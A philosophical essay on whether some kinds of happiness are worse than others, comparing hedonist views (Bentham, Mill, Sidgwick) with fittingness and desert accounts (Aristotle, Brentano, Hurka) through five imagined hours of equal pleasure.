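# Good and bad kinds of happiness: whether they differ in principle, and what the difference depends on

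## What is meant by happiness, and in what ways it can be called bad

Most people think happiness is good, but most can also name kinds that seem hardly worth having, such as a torturer's delight in his work, the contentment of a husband who does not know that his wife despises him, or the bliss of a drug. Philosophers have disagreed about such cases since antiquity. Some hold that the happiness itself is as good as any other, and that only what comes with it is bad, such as a victim's pain or a later addiction. The main defenders of this view are hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good for its own sake and only displeasure is bad for its own sake. Others hold that the happiness itself is worth less, or nothing, but they disagree about whether this depends on how it feels, what it is about, whether it rests on truth, or whether the person would stand by it.

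Part of the quarrel is verbal, because people use both "happiness" and "bad" in several senses.

### Four meanings of "happiness"

Roughly two thirds of people use "happiness" to mean an emotional state, and the other third use it to mean well-being, or how well a life goes for the person living it. Happier Lives Institute's *What does happiness mean?* (2025) draws these figures from recent experiments on ordinary usage. It also points out that the World Happiness Report ranks countries by how satisfied people say they are with their lives, which is neither of these.

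The British utilitarians, who judged actions by the happiness they produced, thought happiness could be added up. Henry Sidgwick defined the greatest happiness as the largest possible surplus of pleasure over pain, with each amount of pain cancelling an equal amount of pleasure. On this account, a woman has had a happy year if her pleasures outweighed her pains, whatever she thinks of the year when she looks back. Heathwood's *Happiness and Well-Being* discusses Daniel Haybron's well-known objection that eating a cracker gives a little pleasure but need not make anyone happier. Some hedonists answer that the cracker does add happiness, but too little to notice. That answer does not cover strong sensations, since someone who has learned not to let brief, violent headaches bother her may feel a lot of pain without any unhappiness.

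Other philosophers, and many psychologists, identify happiness with satisfaction with one's life as a whole. This view is attractive because it lets each person judge her own happiness, but that also causes its difficulties. Heathwood imagines someone with a high-powered career who judges that her life meets her ideals but spends nearly every day anxious, annoyed or exhausted. On this view she is happy, while a dog never can be, because dogs have no opinion of their lives. People's opinions of their lives can also change for trivial reasons. In one experiment by the psychologist Norbert Schwarz, people who had just found a dime on a copying machine reported more satisfaction with their whole lives. Researchers still dispute how much such results discredit these reports.

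On a newer account, happiness is an overall emotional condition, closer to the opposite of depression than of pain. In Haybron's version (*Happiness and the Metaphysics of Affect*, 2022), being happy consists largely in dispositions, such as a readiness to fall into a relaxed or cheerful mood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) gives an example that shows how this differs from adding up pleasures. A deeply distressed woman keeps so busy that most of her hours are pleasant, apart from fits of tears when things go quiet. Her pleasures may well outweigh her pains, but her emotional condition is poor.

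Lastly, "happiness" can mean a life that is going well, as it usually does in translations of Aristotle. Calling someone happy in this sense is a value judgement. Two people can agree on every fact about Genghis Khan's moods and conquests and still disagree about whether he had a happy life, because one thinks a life goes well when you get what you want and the other thinks a life of evildoing goes badly.

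This last sense is poorly suited to asking whether some happiness is bad. If happiness means a life going well for the person living it, then happiness that does that person no good is a contradiction, and the definition settles much of the dispute. The other three senses leave the value of happiness open. From here on, "happiness" means a surplus of pleasure over displeasure across a stretch of time, unless another sense is specified. This definition is practical because it lets us hold the amount of pleasure fixed and vary everything else, but using it does not imply that the utilitarians were right about what the word means.

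### Pleasure as a feeling and as an attitude

Pleasure here means anything that feels good or that someone enjoys. Massin's *On pleasures* opens with a list of things people take pleasure in, which includes entering a hot bath, scratching an itch, offering a gift, searching for the truth, humiliating an enemy and torturing a cat.

Philosophers commonly separate sensory pleasure, such as the taste of a peach, from attitudinal pleasure, which is being pleased about something. Heathwood, for example, was pleased that Tiger Woods won the Masters golf tournament in 2019. Being pleased in this way is an attitude, a state of mind directed at something, like a belief or a hope. Bramble, however, in *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being*, finds it odd to call being pleased about something a pleasure at all, though it may bring pleasure with it.

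The simplest theory of what makes any of these states a pleasure is that pleasure is a distinct sensation, which a massage or a piece of good news can cause, and which nobody could describe to a person who had never felt it. The standard objection is that there seems to be no such common sensation. Getting a foot massage and solving a crossword clue are both pleasant, but they do not appear to feel alike in any respect. A more careful theory treats pleasantness as a dimension along which experiences vary, as sounds vary in loudness. A trumpet and a jackhammer sound nothing like each other, yet both are loud. The comparison also explains why nobody has pleasure without some other experience for it to belong to, since there is no loudness without a sound. But two sounds that are exactly alike must be equally loud, whereas Heathwood argues that the same taste of olives can be pleasant to one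 man and unpleasant to another.

Attitude theorists start from the olive example. They hold that an experience is pleasant because the person having it likes it, or wants it for its own sake while it is going on. The taste can then be the same for both men, and only their liking for it differs. Heathwood (2013) adds in *Hedonism* that it would be strange to insist that a creature is in pain if it has the supposed sensation of pain but is not in the least bothered by it, or by anything else.

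Bramble, who thinks pleasure is a feeling, replies that if liking turns a neutral experience into a pleasant one, there must be a neutral experience underneath, which is hard to find in euphoria. The explanation also seems backwards, since people like an orgasm because it is pleasant. And some pleasures go unnoticed. A patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks realised how much smells had added to his life only when he lost his sense of smell, and it is not obvious how he could have wanted sensations he had never thought about. Bramble also argues that people observe their own experience poorly, and that a common feeling might be spread so thinly through both the massage and the crossword that people don't notice it when they examine either. That weakens the objection but gives no positive evidence of the feeling. The example of the olives counts only against the comparison with loudness, because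 a separate sensation of pleasure could accompany the taste in one man and be missing in the other. Neither side has a decisive argument.

Whether pleasure is a feeling or an attitude matters to the question of good and bad happiness because it affects whether the thing enjoyed belongs to the pleasure. If joy at a friend's success is a feeling set off by the news, the success is not part of the joy. If the joy is an attitude towards the success, a full description of it must mention the success, and criticising what a pleasure is about means criticising the pleasure itself. The attitude theory of sensory pleasure is a halfway position, since what the person likes or wants is her own experience and nothing in the world beyond it.

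### Cause and object

Massin notes that the phrase "it gave her pleasure" is ambiguous. "It" can be the cause of her pleasure, the object of her pleasure (what she took pleasure in), or both.

The cause of happiness and its object, meaning what the person is happy about, usually coincide closely, but they can differ. Suppose a man has been low for months, and his sister passes her medical exams. Ordinarily he would register the news and feel nothing, but today he has taken a drug that lifts his mood, and he is delighted for her. The drug caused his delight, with help from the news, but he is delighted about his sister's success, which is real, and not about the drug, which he may have forgotten taking. So a complaint that his happiness is "chemical" concerns its cause, and leaves open whether anything is wrong with its object.

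A pleasure can also have an object that does not exist, though presumably every pleasure has a real cause. If the sister had failed and lied to him, her lie would have caused his pleasure, but the success he rejoiced in would never have happened.

### Final, instrumental and intrinsic value

A thing has instrumental value if it is good because of what it leads to, and final value if it is good for its own sake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* illustrates instrumental value with money, which would be useless if nobody ever sold anything. Heathwood tells the two apart by imagining that someone gets the thing without its usual effects. A lottery winner might lose all the money the same week in a foolish investment, or a person with no teeth might get a dental check-up. The benefit seems to disappear in both cases, so the win and the check-up seem to have only instrumental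 value. Hedonists and most of their opponents agree that at least some pleasure is good even without its usual effects.

"Intrinsic value" has more than one meaning. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, use it for value that depends only on a thing's internal properties, and they note that traditional moral philosophy did not distinguish this from final value. The two may differ, however. A widow might treasure her wedding ring for its own sake, and not for its price or looks, although a perfect copy would mean nothing to her. If she is right to, the ring has final value that depends on its history. Many writers ignore the difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the intrinsically valuable as what is valuable for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* mention that the term sometimes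 means value that does not derive from anything else. In older texts, "pleasure is intrinsically good" is usually best read as "pleasure is finally good".

The difference between final and intrinsic value matters for pleasure because a true report and a false one can produce experiences that feel the same. Whether those experiences could still differ in value is a question about final value, and anyone who equates final with intrinsic value has largely answered it before considering any cases.

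### Four complaints against a pleasure

A person who calls a pleasure bad may mean that it has bad effects. A night of drinking ends in a hangover, and a drug may lead to addiction. Everyone accepts this complaint, and hedonists have made it as forcefully as anyone, since these effects consist largely of later displeasure.

Calling someone's happiness bad may also be a complaint about their character. A man who laughs at a stranger's fall shows something unattractive about himself, and perhaps something about what he would do given the chance. A hedonist can accept this too, because a pleasure can be good evidence of a bad character, as a fever is of an infection, but that evidence alone does not determine the pleasure's value.

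A different complaint is that the pleasure makes the world no better. Heathwood considers the serial killer Ted Bundy, who by one account took pleasure in his victims' pain. His acts were monstrous, but one can still ask whether, given that he committed them, his enjoyment slightly offset the evil. Many people are inclined to think it made matters worse.

The remaining complaint is that the pleasure does not make its owner's life better for him. This concerns well-being, which differs from moral goodness. Heathwood describes a student who gives up meat because she thinks morality requires it. She then enjoys her meals less and feels less close to her friends, and her health suffers because she does not know how to eat well without meat. If she is right about morality, the change makes her life morally better but worse for her. What is good for a person can also differ from what is good for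 the world. For example, an undeserving man may receive a benefit that improves his life but, some would say, does not make the world better.

The serious dispute is over these last two complaints, the one about the world and the one about the person who is happy. They need separate answers, because someone might hold that Bundy's pleasure was good for Bundy but made the world no better.

### Five hours of equal pleasure

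Five imaginary cases make the dispute easier to follow. In each, a person has one hour of pleasure at intensity 10, on whatever scale measures pleasure.

A woman reads a message that her closest friend has won a post the friend had wanted for years, and she is overjoyed. A second case is identical, including the wording of the message and how her joy feels, except that the message is mistaken and she never finds out. In a third, a surgeon's electrode produces an hour of euphoria in a man who is not pleased about anything. In a fourth, a man hears that a rival has broken a leg, and gloats. In the last, a woman who has gone without schooling, money or any say in her own affairs since childhood has learned to want very little, and is content with her life.

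| Case | Cause of the pleasure | Object of the pleasure | Is the object real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | A true message | The friend's success | Yes |
| False report | A mistaken message | The friend's success | No |
| Electrode | Stimulation of the brain | None | – |
| Rival's injury | News of the injury | The injury | Yes |
| Trained contentment | Lifelong deprivation | Her lot in life | Yes |

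The five cases are set up to exclude the first two complaints. None of the five hours has any later effect on the person or anyone else. The rival's leg would have been broken even if nobody had enjoyed it, and the deprived woman's circumstances would be the same if she were miserable. The five people are otherwise as similar in moral character as the cases allow.

The pleasures in these cases are equal in amount, but only the joy at the real success and the joy at the false report feel exactly alike; gloating presumably does not feel like euphoria. Contentment is normally milder than joy, so the contentment in the last case must be unusually strong. The electrode case is clearest as an example of pleasure without an object if pleasure is a feeling. An attitude theorist would add that the man likes the sensation itself, so his pleasure does have an object, though only within his own mind.

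If the amount of a pleasure is its intensity multiplied by its duration, each hour comes to 10 units. A critic of any one of these hours might say that it is worth 6, nothing, or less than nothing, so that an hour of dreamless sleep would have been better. He might also give one figure for the person and another for the world.

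## The view that only the felt experience counts

The simplest view is that all five hours are worth 10. The man gloating over his rival's broken leg has as good an hour as the woman whose friend really got the post, and so does the woman who read the mistaken message. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, held a view close to this. John Stuart Mill, who was raised on Bentham's ideas, was also a hedonist, but he thought that one pleasure could be better than another of the same size.

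### Bentham's measures

Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), lists seven measures of pleasure and pain. Someone judging a single pleasure looks at its intensity and duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. Someone judging the act that produces it also looks at fecundity, the chance that more pleasures will follow, and purity, the chance that pains won't. The last measure, extent, is the number of people the act affects.

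Of Bentham's dimensions of pleasure, only intensity and duration measure how good a pleasure is for its own sake. Bentham remarks that fecundity and purity strictly belong to the act and not to the pleasure, so they measure instrumental value. Extent is the number of people affected. Certainty and nearness help a person choose between future pleasures, but an hour of pleasure next year will feel no weaker because it is a year away. Nelson (2020), in *A Defense of Basic Prudential Hedonism*, is not sure that Bentham drew this conclusion, since Bentham listed certainty and nearness among the things that affect a pleasure's value to a person. Nelson defends the purely quantitative view and knows of only one other philosopher, Torbjörn Tännsjö, who explicitly endorses it.

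On the quantitative view, a pleasure's value depends only on its amount, which is its intensity times its duration. If the intensity varies, we add it up moment by moment. If h(t) is how pleasant a person's experience is at time t, with negative numbers for unpleasant experience, her welfare over a period is the integral of h(t) over that period. Suppose a man drinks for four hours at intensity 6, then has a hangover for ten hours at intensity −3. The drinking adds 24 units and the hangover subtracts 30, so he ends up 6 units worse off than if he had felt nothing. Bentham would call his pleasure impure and the evening a mistake, but the 24 units are as good as 24 units from anything else. The theory requires that such numbers exist, which is a large assumption, but not that anyone can measure them. Bentham did not expect people to do the whole calculation before every decision.

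Bentham applied the view to malice. In Chapter X of the book, on motives, he argues that pleasure is the only good and pain the only evil, whatever sort of pleasure or pain it may be. Since he takes a motive to be only the prospect of some pleasure or pain, he concludes that no motive is bad in itself. A footnote discusses ill-will, where the motive is the pleasure a man gets from the thought of his adversary's pain. Bentham writes that even this "wretched pleasure" is good taken by itself, and that while it lasts it is "as good as any other that is not more intense". He adds that it must be impure, by which he means only that pains are likely to follow it.

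### Same pleasures, same welfare

Berkovski (2012), in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, gives a more general statement, which he calls standard hedonism. It holds that pleasure is a class of psychological states, and that any two individuals who have exactly the same pleasures, in any two possible situations, necessarily have the same amount of welfare. Philosophers say that welfare supervenes on pleasure, meaning that welfare cannot differ unless pleasure does. Pains count in the same way. On this view, if one person enjoys eating a frog exactly as much as another enjoys ice cream, the two experiences contribute equally to their welfare. Berkovski points out that the same holds for equal pleasures in giving to charity and in torture.

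Those examples go a little beyond the definition, which implies only that people with the *same* pleasures are equally well off. To compare people with different pleasures, a hedonist needs something like Bentham's measures. The definition also depends on what makes two pleasures the same. If the object of a pleasure is part of it, the joy at the real success and the joy at the false report are different pleasures, and the definition leaves open whether they are equally good. Berkovski considers a similar move, where seeing the White House and seeing a perfect replica yield distinct pleasures, and replies that it changes the concept of pleasure. A hedonist who wants to count the two joys as equally good should therefore say that welfare depends on how pleasures feel.

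All this concerns what is good for the person, whereas *The Consistency of Qualitative Hedonism* (Fletcher 2008) discusses hedonism as a theory of what makes outcomes good. A hedonist of this kind must give the gloating man's hour 10 for the world as well as 10 for him. Someone who is a hedonist only about well-being may think the hour makes the world no better. Neither kind has to approve of what people do for pleasure. Fletcher notes that hedonism is a theory of what is good, not of which acts are right, so a hedonist could consistently believe that people have rights that no amount of pleasure justifies violating.

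### Why only experience might matter

Nelson attributes the appeal of the quantitative view to how pleasure and pain feel. It seems almost redundant to say that pleasure feels good, and nobody with a migraine needs an argument that it is bad for her. He offers this as a reason to take hedonism seriously, not as a proof, which seems right, since knowing from experience that pleasure is good does not tell us that nothing else is. The point has more force against people who deny that certain pleasures are good. Gloating feels good to the man who gloats. If the rest of us learn that pleasure is good by feeling it, then so does he, and a critic has to explain why he should distrust that experience.

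Another argument starts from things that a person never notices. In Berkovski's example, Silvio develops cancer shortly before he dies in a car crash. The tumours cause no symptoms, and he never learns of them. He was less healthy than if he had died in the same crash without cancer, but it seems odd to say that he was worse off. The hedonist generalises from this case and concludes that health, friendship and everything else benefit us only through what we feel.

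The example suits the hedonist because people want health mostly for what it allows them to do and feel. A tumour that affects neither leaves Silvio with everything he wanted health for. Berkovski points out that the best-known objections to hedonism also compare two lives that feel alike. In one of the lives the person is deceived, for example by an unfaithful wife, and many people say that the deceived person is worse off. So comparisons of this kind do not all favour the hedonist, and he needs a reason to trust the verdict about the tumour over the one about the marriage.

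Silverstein (2000), in *In Defense of Happiness*, tries to supply one. He is answering the objection based on Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any experiences a person likes, but his argument covers undetected deception generally. It begins with Richard Brandt and Peter Railton's psychological theory that when pursuing something makes us happy, our desire for it grows until we want it for itself. A student who takes up philosophy because she enjoys it may later care about it enough to carry on, at least for a while, when the enjoyment stops. Silverstein adds Sidgwick's observation that people who aim only at their own happiness tend not to get it, so experience weakens that aim and strengthens the others. Deception usually ends in suffering, so people who learned their desires in this way would come to hate being deceived, and would still hate it when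 they imagined a deception that did no harm.

This is a good explanation of why someone might rate the joy at the false report lower even if it were worth just as much. But an account of how people came to care about truth does not show that they are wrong to care about it. The student's love of philosophy also began in enjoyment, and nobody infers from this that understanding is worthless to her. Silverstein goes further and claims that since all our desires lead back to happiness, the best explanation is that happiness alone is good for us. That doesn't seem to follow, both because he admits that happiness may not be the only source of desire and because a thing can cause all our desires without being the only thing worth desiring.

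He also adopts D. W. Haslett's challenge to explain why something that could never affect our experiences should make us worse off. If the woman with the mistaken message learned of the mistake, she might answer that she had wanted her friend to get the post and her friend had not got it. A hedonist will say that this is no reason. But if asked why pleasure benefits anyone, the hedonist can only point to what pleasure is like, and it is not clear why that should count as a reason if her answer does not.

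None of this refutes the quantitative view, which also has the advantage of simplicity. Nelson relies on that advantage, but only as a tiebreaker between otherwise equally plausible theories.

The quantitative hedonist can object to bad happiness on more grounds than his critics sometimes allow. Besides pointing to hangovers and nasty characters, he can say that the deprived woman's contentment conceals an enormous loss, because with schooling and money she would probably have had far more pleasure over her life. On this view, a pleasure is bad if it brings too much pain or makes someone miss too much better pleasure. But he cannot say that any of the five hours, taken by itself, is worth less than 10, let alone that an hour of dreamless sleep would have been better.

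### Mill's higher pleasures

Critics had long complained that hedonism was a doctrine fit for pigs. Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), observes that hedonists since Epicurus had always ranked the pleasures of the mind above those of the body, but mostly because mental pleasures last longer, cost less and are safer. He accepts these reasons, but thinks hedonists could also have said, consistently with their own view, that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable than others simply as pleasures. He argues that since we judge everything else by quality as well as quantity, it would be absurd to judge pleasures by quantity alone.

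Mill tests the quality of pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, leaving aside any feeling that they morally ought to, that pleasure is the more desirable. If they would choose it even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other that their nature is capable of, its quality is so superior that quantity hardly matters. Mill is confident that people who know both kinds prefer a way of life that uses their higher faculties, and that few would agree to become an animal in return for all the pleasures an animal can have. He holds that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question.

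Fletcher compares the pleasure one person gets from reading Plato with the pleasure another gets from skimming stones across a lake. Each pleasure has a duration of 20 and an intensity of 10, so a quantitative hedonist values them equally, at 200 units each. A qualitative hedonist can say that the pleasure of reading Plato is worth more. Fletcher gives no formula for this, but if we multiplied each total by a weight for quality, 3 for Plato and 1 for stones, the pleasures would be worth 600 and 200.

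### Whether Mill is still a hedonist

F. H. Bradley and G. E. Moore, two of hedonism's best-known critics, thought Mill had contradicted himself. Bradley argued that a "higher" pleasure must be either a greater quantity of pleasure, so that quality adds nothing, or higher by some standard other than pleasure, which means giving up hedonism. Moore similarly held that anyone who counts quality treats something other than pleasure, which not all pleasures have, as good in itself. Sidgwick avoided the problem by keeping pleasure as the only good and not counting quality.

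Fletcher replies that Bradley and Moore confuse what has value with what affects how much value it has. The qualitative hedonist claims that the *pleasure* of reading Plato is good, and better than the pleasure of skimming stones, not that reading Plato is itself good. If one person reads Plato and another skims stones, and both are bored, the intensity of their pleasure is zero and so is its value, whatever weight we give to quality. Mill would have a problem only if he thought the bored reader's hour was better than the bored stone-skimmer's, and his theory doesn't require him to think so.

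The widow's ring from the previous section works in the same way. Its history may explain why the ring is valuable for its own sake, without being a second valuable thing she owns. Fletcher's reply therefore seems to answer the charge of contradiction, but almost anyone could use the same method. A philosopher could say that only pleasure has final value, but that true pleasures have more of it than false ones, or deserved pleasures more than undeserved ones. This view would pass Fletcher's test as well as Mill's does, but it abandons the idea that people whose lives feel the same are equally well off. Berkovski develops Moore's objection along these lines. If a pleasure's contribution to welfare depends on something other than a psychological state, then welfare no longer depends on psychological states alone.

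Even a consistent theory needs a reason for counting quality at all. It is easy to see why a longer or more intense pleasure should be worth more, but quality, as Fletcher says, remains rather mysterious, since the pleasures Mill ranks higher don't seem to *feel* superior. It is also hard to see why the pleasure of poetry should be better than an equal pleasure from skittles. Saying that quality gives the right answer about Plato and the stones doesn't help, because the theory was supposed to explain that answer.

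Mill could reply that judges feel a difference between the pleasures. If they feel that the higher pleasure is more enjoyable, the difference is one of quantity after all. If they feel something else, perhaps depth or a sense of understanding, then something in the experience other than its pleasantness makes it more valuable. If they feel no difference, quality lies outside the experience, and by Haslett's standard it could not matter to anyone. The second possibility is the most promising for someone who thinks that only experience counts, but it is awkward for a hedonist.

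### How reliable the judges are

Asking people who have tried both is a sensible way to compare two wines. Mill argues that we have no better method even for comparing quantities of pleasure or pain, since only people who have had both pains can tell us which is sharper.

The comparison is not quite fair. A patient who calls one pain sharper is describing the pains, but a man who would rather be Socrates than a contented fool may be thinking of much besides pleasure. In explaining this preference, Mill himself mentions pride, the love of liberty and, above all, a sense of dignity. He also moves, without saying so, from comparing pleasures to comparing whole ways of life. He asks his judges to ignore moral obligation, but not their wish to know things or to remain the sort of people they are.

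Silverstein's defence of hedonism further weakens Mill's appeal to the preferences of experienced judges. He argues that people refuse to enter the experience machine partly because they also judge lives by how admirable they are and how well they develop human abilities, and cannot separate these standards from the question of what is good for them. He also imagines tobacco companies adding a chemical that makes nearly everyone crave cigarettes for their own sake without enjoying them. The smokers refuse a cure that would let them pursue their own happiness. They have wide experience of smoking and agree with one another, but smoking does them no good. Mill's judges differ from these smokers because they enjoy what they choose. Still, if strong and widespread preferences can be such poor evidence about well-being, a hedonist who uses this argument against Nozick can hardly treat the preferences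 of Mill's judges as final.

Another question is who counts as a qualified judge of pleasures. Many educated people spend their evenings on what Mill would consider lower pleasures. He says that some give in to temptation, like people who ruin their health though they know health is better, and that others have lost the capacity for higher pleasures, which is "a very tender plant" and dies without nourishment. Both happen, but if preferring the lower pleasure is the only sign of a lost capacity, nobody's preference could ever count against Mill. We would need a separate sign, such as finding Plato boring after once enjoying him. A retired professor who still loves reading Plato on Sundays, but calmly prefers gardening the rest of the week, seems fully qualified and still prefers the lower pleasure. Mill doubts that such people exist but gives no evidence, and most readers could probably name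 one.

Mill's judges are supposed to know both kinds of pleasure, but none of them has been a pig. Socrates enjoyed his dinner with a human mind, so he could only guess what it is like for a pig to eat with nothing else on its mind.

When the judges disagree, Mill lets the majority decide. This is reasonable if their votes are evidence of some further fact about the pleasures, although the majority could then be wrong. It is harder to accept if the votes are supposed to *make* one pleasure better. A woman who knows both opera and football well, and enjoys them equally, would then have to accept that her evenings at the opera are better for her because sixty out of a hundred other people prefer opera.

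If we accept the judges anyway, Mill can rank the five hours, but a low rank does not make a pleasure bad. In Fletcher's formulation, every instance of pleasure has some final value, so low quality cannot reduce a pleasure's value to zero. A follower of Mill might give the electrode 3 and the gloating 2, but would still have to prefer either to an hour of dreamless sleep.

Mill has most to say about the deprived woman. He distinguishes happiness from contentment, and remarks that a creature with little capacity for enjoyment has the best chance of being fully satisfied. Her circumstances may have killed her capacity for higher pleasures before she could use it. If so, she is content with lower pleasures, and her satisfaction is not good evidence of their worth, because she has no experience of higher ones to compare them with. But this objection concerns the pleasures she is missing. If she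 enjoyed higher pleasures despite her deprivation, it would not make them less valuable.

The judges have no basis for choosing between the joy at the real success and the joy at the false report, because the two feel identical. If they are told which is which, they will presumably prefer the real one, but then they are choosing between situations, not feelings. According to Silverstein, the philosopher Wendy Donner lets the source count by treating it as part of the experience, along with the feel, so pleasures from real life can be higher in quality than hallucinatory ones. He fairly objects that this removes the distinction between experience and external fact on which hedonism depends.

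### Haydn and the oyster

The philosopher Roger Crisp devised a case that tests both versions. You are a soul waiting for a life, and you can choose between the composer Joseph Haydn's and an oyster's. Haydn's life is fairly long and full of success and enjoyment, while the oyster's has only the simplest possible pleasure. You ask for Haydn's. You then learn that the oyster can live as long as you like, even for millions of years.

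Haydn lived for 77 years. Suppose his experience had an average intensity of 5, so that his life totals 385 units (intensity times years). If the oyster's pleasure has an intensity of 0.001, the oyster overtakes him after 385,000 years, and from then on the quantitative hedonist must say that it has the better life. Giving Haydn's pleasures any fixed weight for quality only postpones this. With a weight of 100, the oyster overtakes him after 38.5 million years.

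Mill says his judges would not give up the higher pleasure for any quantity of the lower that their nature is capable of. Their verdict does not cover the oyster case, though it seems to, because human nature is not capable of a million years of any pleasure. If we extend the verdict and hold that no amount of lower pleasure can outweigh any amount of higher pleasure, then one mildly enjoyable minute of reading Plato is better than a lifetime of good meals, which is about as hard to believe as the claim about the oyster.

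A less drastic answer is that the oyster's pleasures might add up towards 300 units for ever and never reach Haydn's 385. But then the oyster's later years must be worth less than its earlier ones, although they feel exactly the same. Bramble accepts a conclusion of this sort, because he thinks that a pleasure which brings nothing new in kind adds nothing to the value of a life. He compares pleasures to the colours in a painting. A tiny picture in many bright colours may be more colourful than a huge one in two drab shades, and adding more of the same drab paint will not change that. That may well be true of colourfulness, but a variety of merely decent dishes is not more *pleasant* than a plate of one's favourite food, even if it makes for a better evening, so variety seems to be a separate advantage. Crisp himself suggests that the oyster's life keeps getting more enjoyable but perhaps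 never becomes as enjoyable as Haydn's. Here too it is hard to see how equal additions of pleasure could fail to eventually reach Haydn's total.

The hedonist can also accept that the oyster's life, if long enough, is better than Haydn's. People who consider the offer probably imagine being bored, though an oyster doesn't get bored, and nobody has much sense of the difference between ten thousand years and ten million. Haydn's life is also more admirable than an oyster's, but a life can be more admirable without being better for the one who lives it. These points weaken the example, but many people will still prefer Haydn's life after considering them.

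### Experience without hedonism

Someone can believe that only experience affects how well a life goes without believing that pleasure is the only good thing in experience. Novelty, beauty, a sense of understanding oneself and the warmth of human company might also count. On one version of this view, the balance of pleasure over pain determines how well someone is doing up to a certain level. Above that level, the other features matter more and more, but only in experiences that are at least partly pleasant. This explains why novelty is no use to a person in agony. It also handles the case of Haydn and the oyster, since only Haydn can rise above the level that pleasure alone can reach.

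Some people with Alzheimer's disease are cheerful nearly all the time and may feel more pleasure than they did before the illness. Yet they seem to have lost something even in their experience, because they can no longer connect one part of it with another. A hedonist has to explain this loss by the pleasures it prevents, and those may be too few to account for it.

Another example comes from Ingmar Bergman's *Scenes from a Marriage*, in which a wife begs to see a photograph of her husband's new lover. Some viewers find the scene devastating, not at all pleasant, and well worth watching. If they are right, something in experience besides pleasure is worth having. But anyone who thinks an experience's other features count only if it is at least a little pleasant would have to say that the scene did those viewers no good.

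Hedonists reply that novelty, beauty and company matter only because they so reliably bring pleasure, and that one good makes a simpler theory than a list of goods. But that simplicity matters little if pleasure is only part of what makes experiences valuable, as the case of the cheerful patients suggests.

Giving up hedonism in this way lets us judge the five hours more finely. The electrode produces euphoria and little else, so an hour of it could be worth less than an equally pleasant hour of joy. Gloating has no warmth, and the deprived woman's contentment may be narrow and repetitive. But the two women with their messages feel the same closeness to their friends, the same pride and the same surprise. If only felt experience counts, their hours must have the same value, however many kinds of good experience we recognise.

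## The view that happiness must be fitting or deserved

Many philosophers have held that a pleasure can suit or fail to suit its object, as fear suits a charging bull but not a kitten, and that an unsuitable pleasure is worth less. Gloating over a rival's broken leg may feel as good as joy, but the injury is nothing to be pleased about. Others consider whether the person deserves to be happy. If a murderer escapes justice and spends thirty contented years growing roses, he is enjoying something innocent, yet many people think he should not be so happy.

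### Pleasure in good things and in bad things

Aristotle thought that a pleasure is as good as the activity it belongs to. In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that each activity has its own proper pleasure, such as the pleasure that people who love geometry take in doing it. This pleasure keeps the activity going, while pleasure from another source disrupts it almost as pain does. For example, someone who loves the flute cannot follow an argument while a flautist is playing nearby. Aristotle concludes that the proper pleasures of good activities are good and those of bad activities are bad, just as desires for noble things deserve praise and desires for shameful things deserve blame.

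The comparison with desire supports his view less than it seems to. We blame someone for a shameful desire partly because they may act on it and partly because it is a sign of bad character. A hedonist can make both complaints about a pleasure and still hold that it is no less good in itself.

Franz Brentano, who taught philosophy in Vienna in the late nineteenth century, was more concerned with attitudes than with activities. Baldwin (1999) explains in *La valeur intrinsèque chez Brentano et Moore* that Brentano took the good to be whatever merits correct love, where "love" covers favourable attitudes generally, including being pleased. Brentano therefore considered pleasure in something bad to be good as pleasure but bad as an incorrect attitude. Moore also thought that such attitudes have a value of their own, and he counted cruelty among the great evils because it involves enjoying someone's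 pain.

Baldwin notes that Brentano simply relies on experience for his account of what makes an attitude correct. We are supposed to notice that our love of knowledge is correct, much as we notice that some judgements are evident. Moore complained in his review, *The Origin of the Knowledge of Right and Wrong* (1903), that Brentano had paid too little attention to the nature of this rightness. The complaint seems fair, because the gloating man may also feel that his delight is correct.

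A recent answer is that pleasure is a way of being aware of something good. *Hedonism reconsidered* (Szutta, Sikora, Szymichowski and colleagues, 2025) adopts this view and concludes that pleasure is mainly an instrumental good and that hedonism fails even in its modified versions. If this is right, gloating resembles an optical illusion, in which something bad looks good. That would explain how a pleasure can be mistaken, but a mistake is not obviously bad in itself. The view therefore gives us a reason to think that gloating has no value, but not that it has negative value.

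### Hurka's rule

The philosopher Thomas Hurka has a more systematic account, which does not need any special experience of correctness. *Right Act, Virtuous Motive* (Hurka 2010) starts from a list of things that are good or evil in themselves, using pleasure and knowledge as example goods and pain and false belief as example evils. Hurka then adds that loving something for its own sake, which includes wanting it, pursuing it and taking pleasure in it, is good if the thing is good and evil if the thing is evil. The reverse is true of hating something for its own sake.

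| Attitude | Towards something good | Towards something evil |
|---|---|---|
| Loving it | Good (joy at a friend's happiness) | Evil (gloating over an injury) |
| Hating it | Evil (envy of a friend's happiness) | Good (compassion for someone in pain) |

The rule is recursive, so it also applies to its own results. If Anna's joy at her friend's happiness is good, then her brother's pleasure at her generosity is also good, and so on.

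Um (2023) sets out the limit Hurka places on these values. Under this limit, which Hurka calls the comparative principle, an attitude is always less good or less evil than its object. For example, Julie's benevolent attitude towards her friend Chan's pleasure is less good than the pleasure itself. Without such a limit, we could improve the world by hurting people so that others could feel sorry for them. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, argues that it cannot be better for there to be pain and compassion for it than for there to be neither. Similarly, it is good to feel ashamed of a vicious impulse, but better not to have the impulse.

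Suppose, as Hurka does in an example, that an attitude can have up to half the value of its object. If the rival's broken leg causes 40 units of pain, the malice in the gloating is worth −20 at worst. But the gloating is also 10 units of pleasure, and Hurka holds that malicious pleasure is good as pleasure and evil as malicious. At worst, then, the hour is worth −10 on balance, and the world would have been better if the man had slept through it. If the rival had only spilt coffee on his shirt, and this had caused him 4 units of pain, the malice would be worth −2 at worst and the hour at least 8. Hurka welcomes this sort of result. He thinks intense pleasure in someone's mild distress can be good on balance, as when people laugh at a slightly malicious joke on television.

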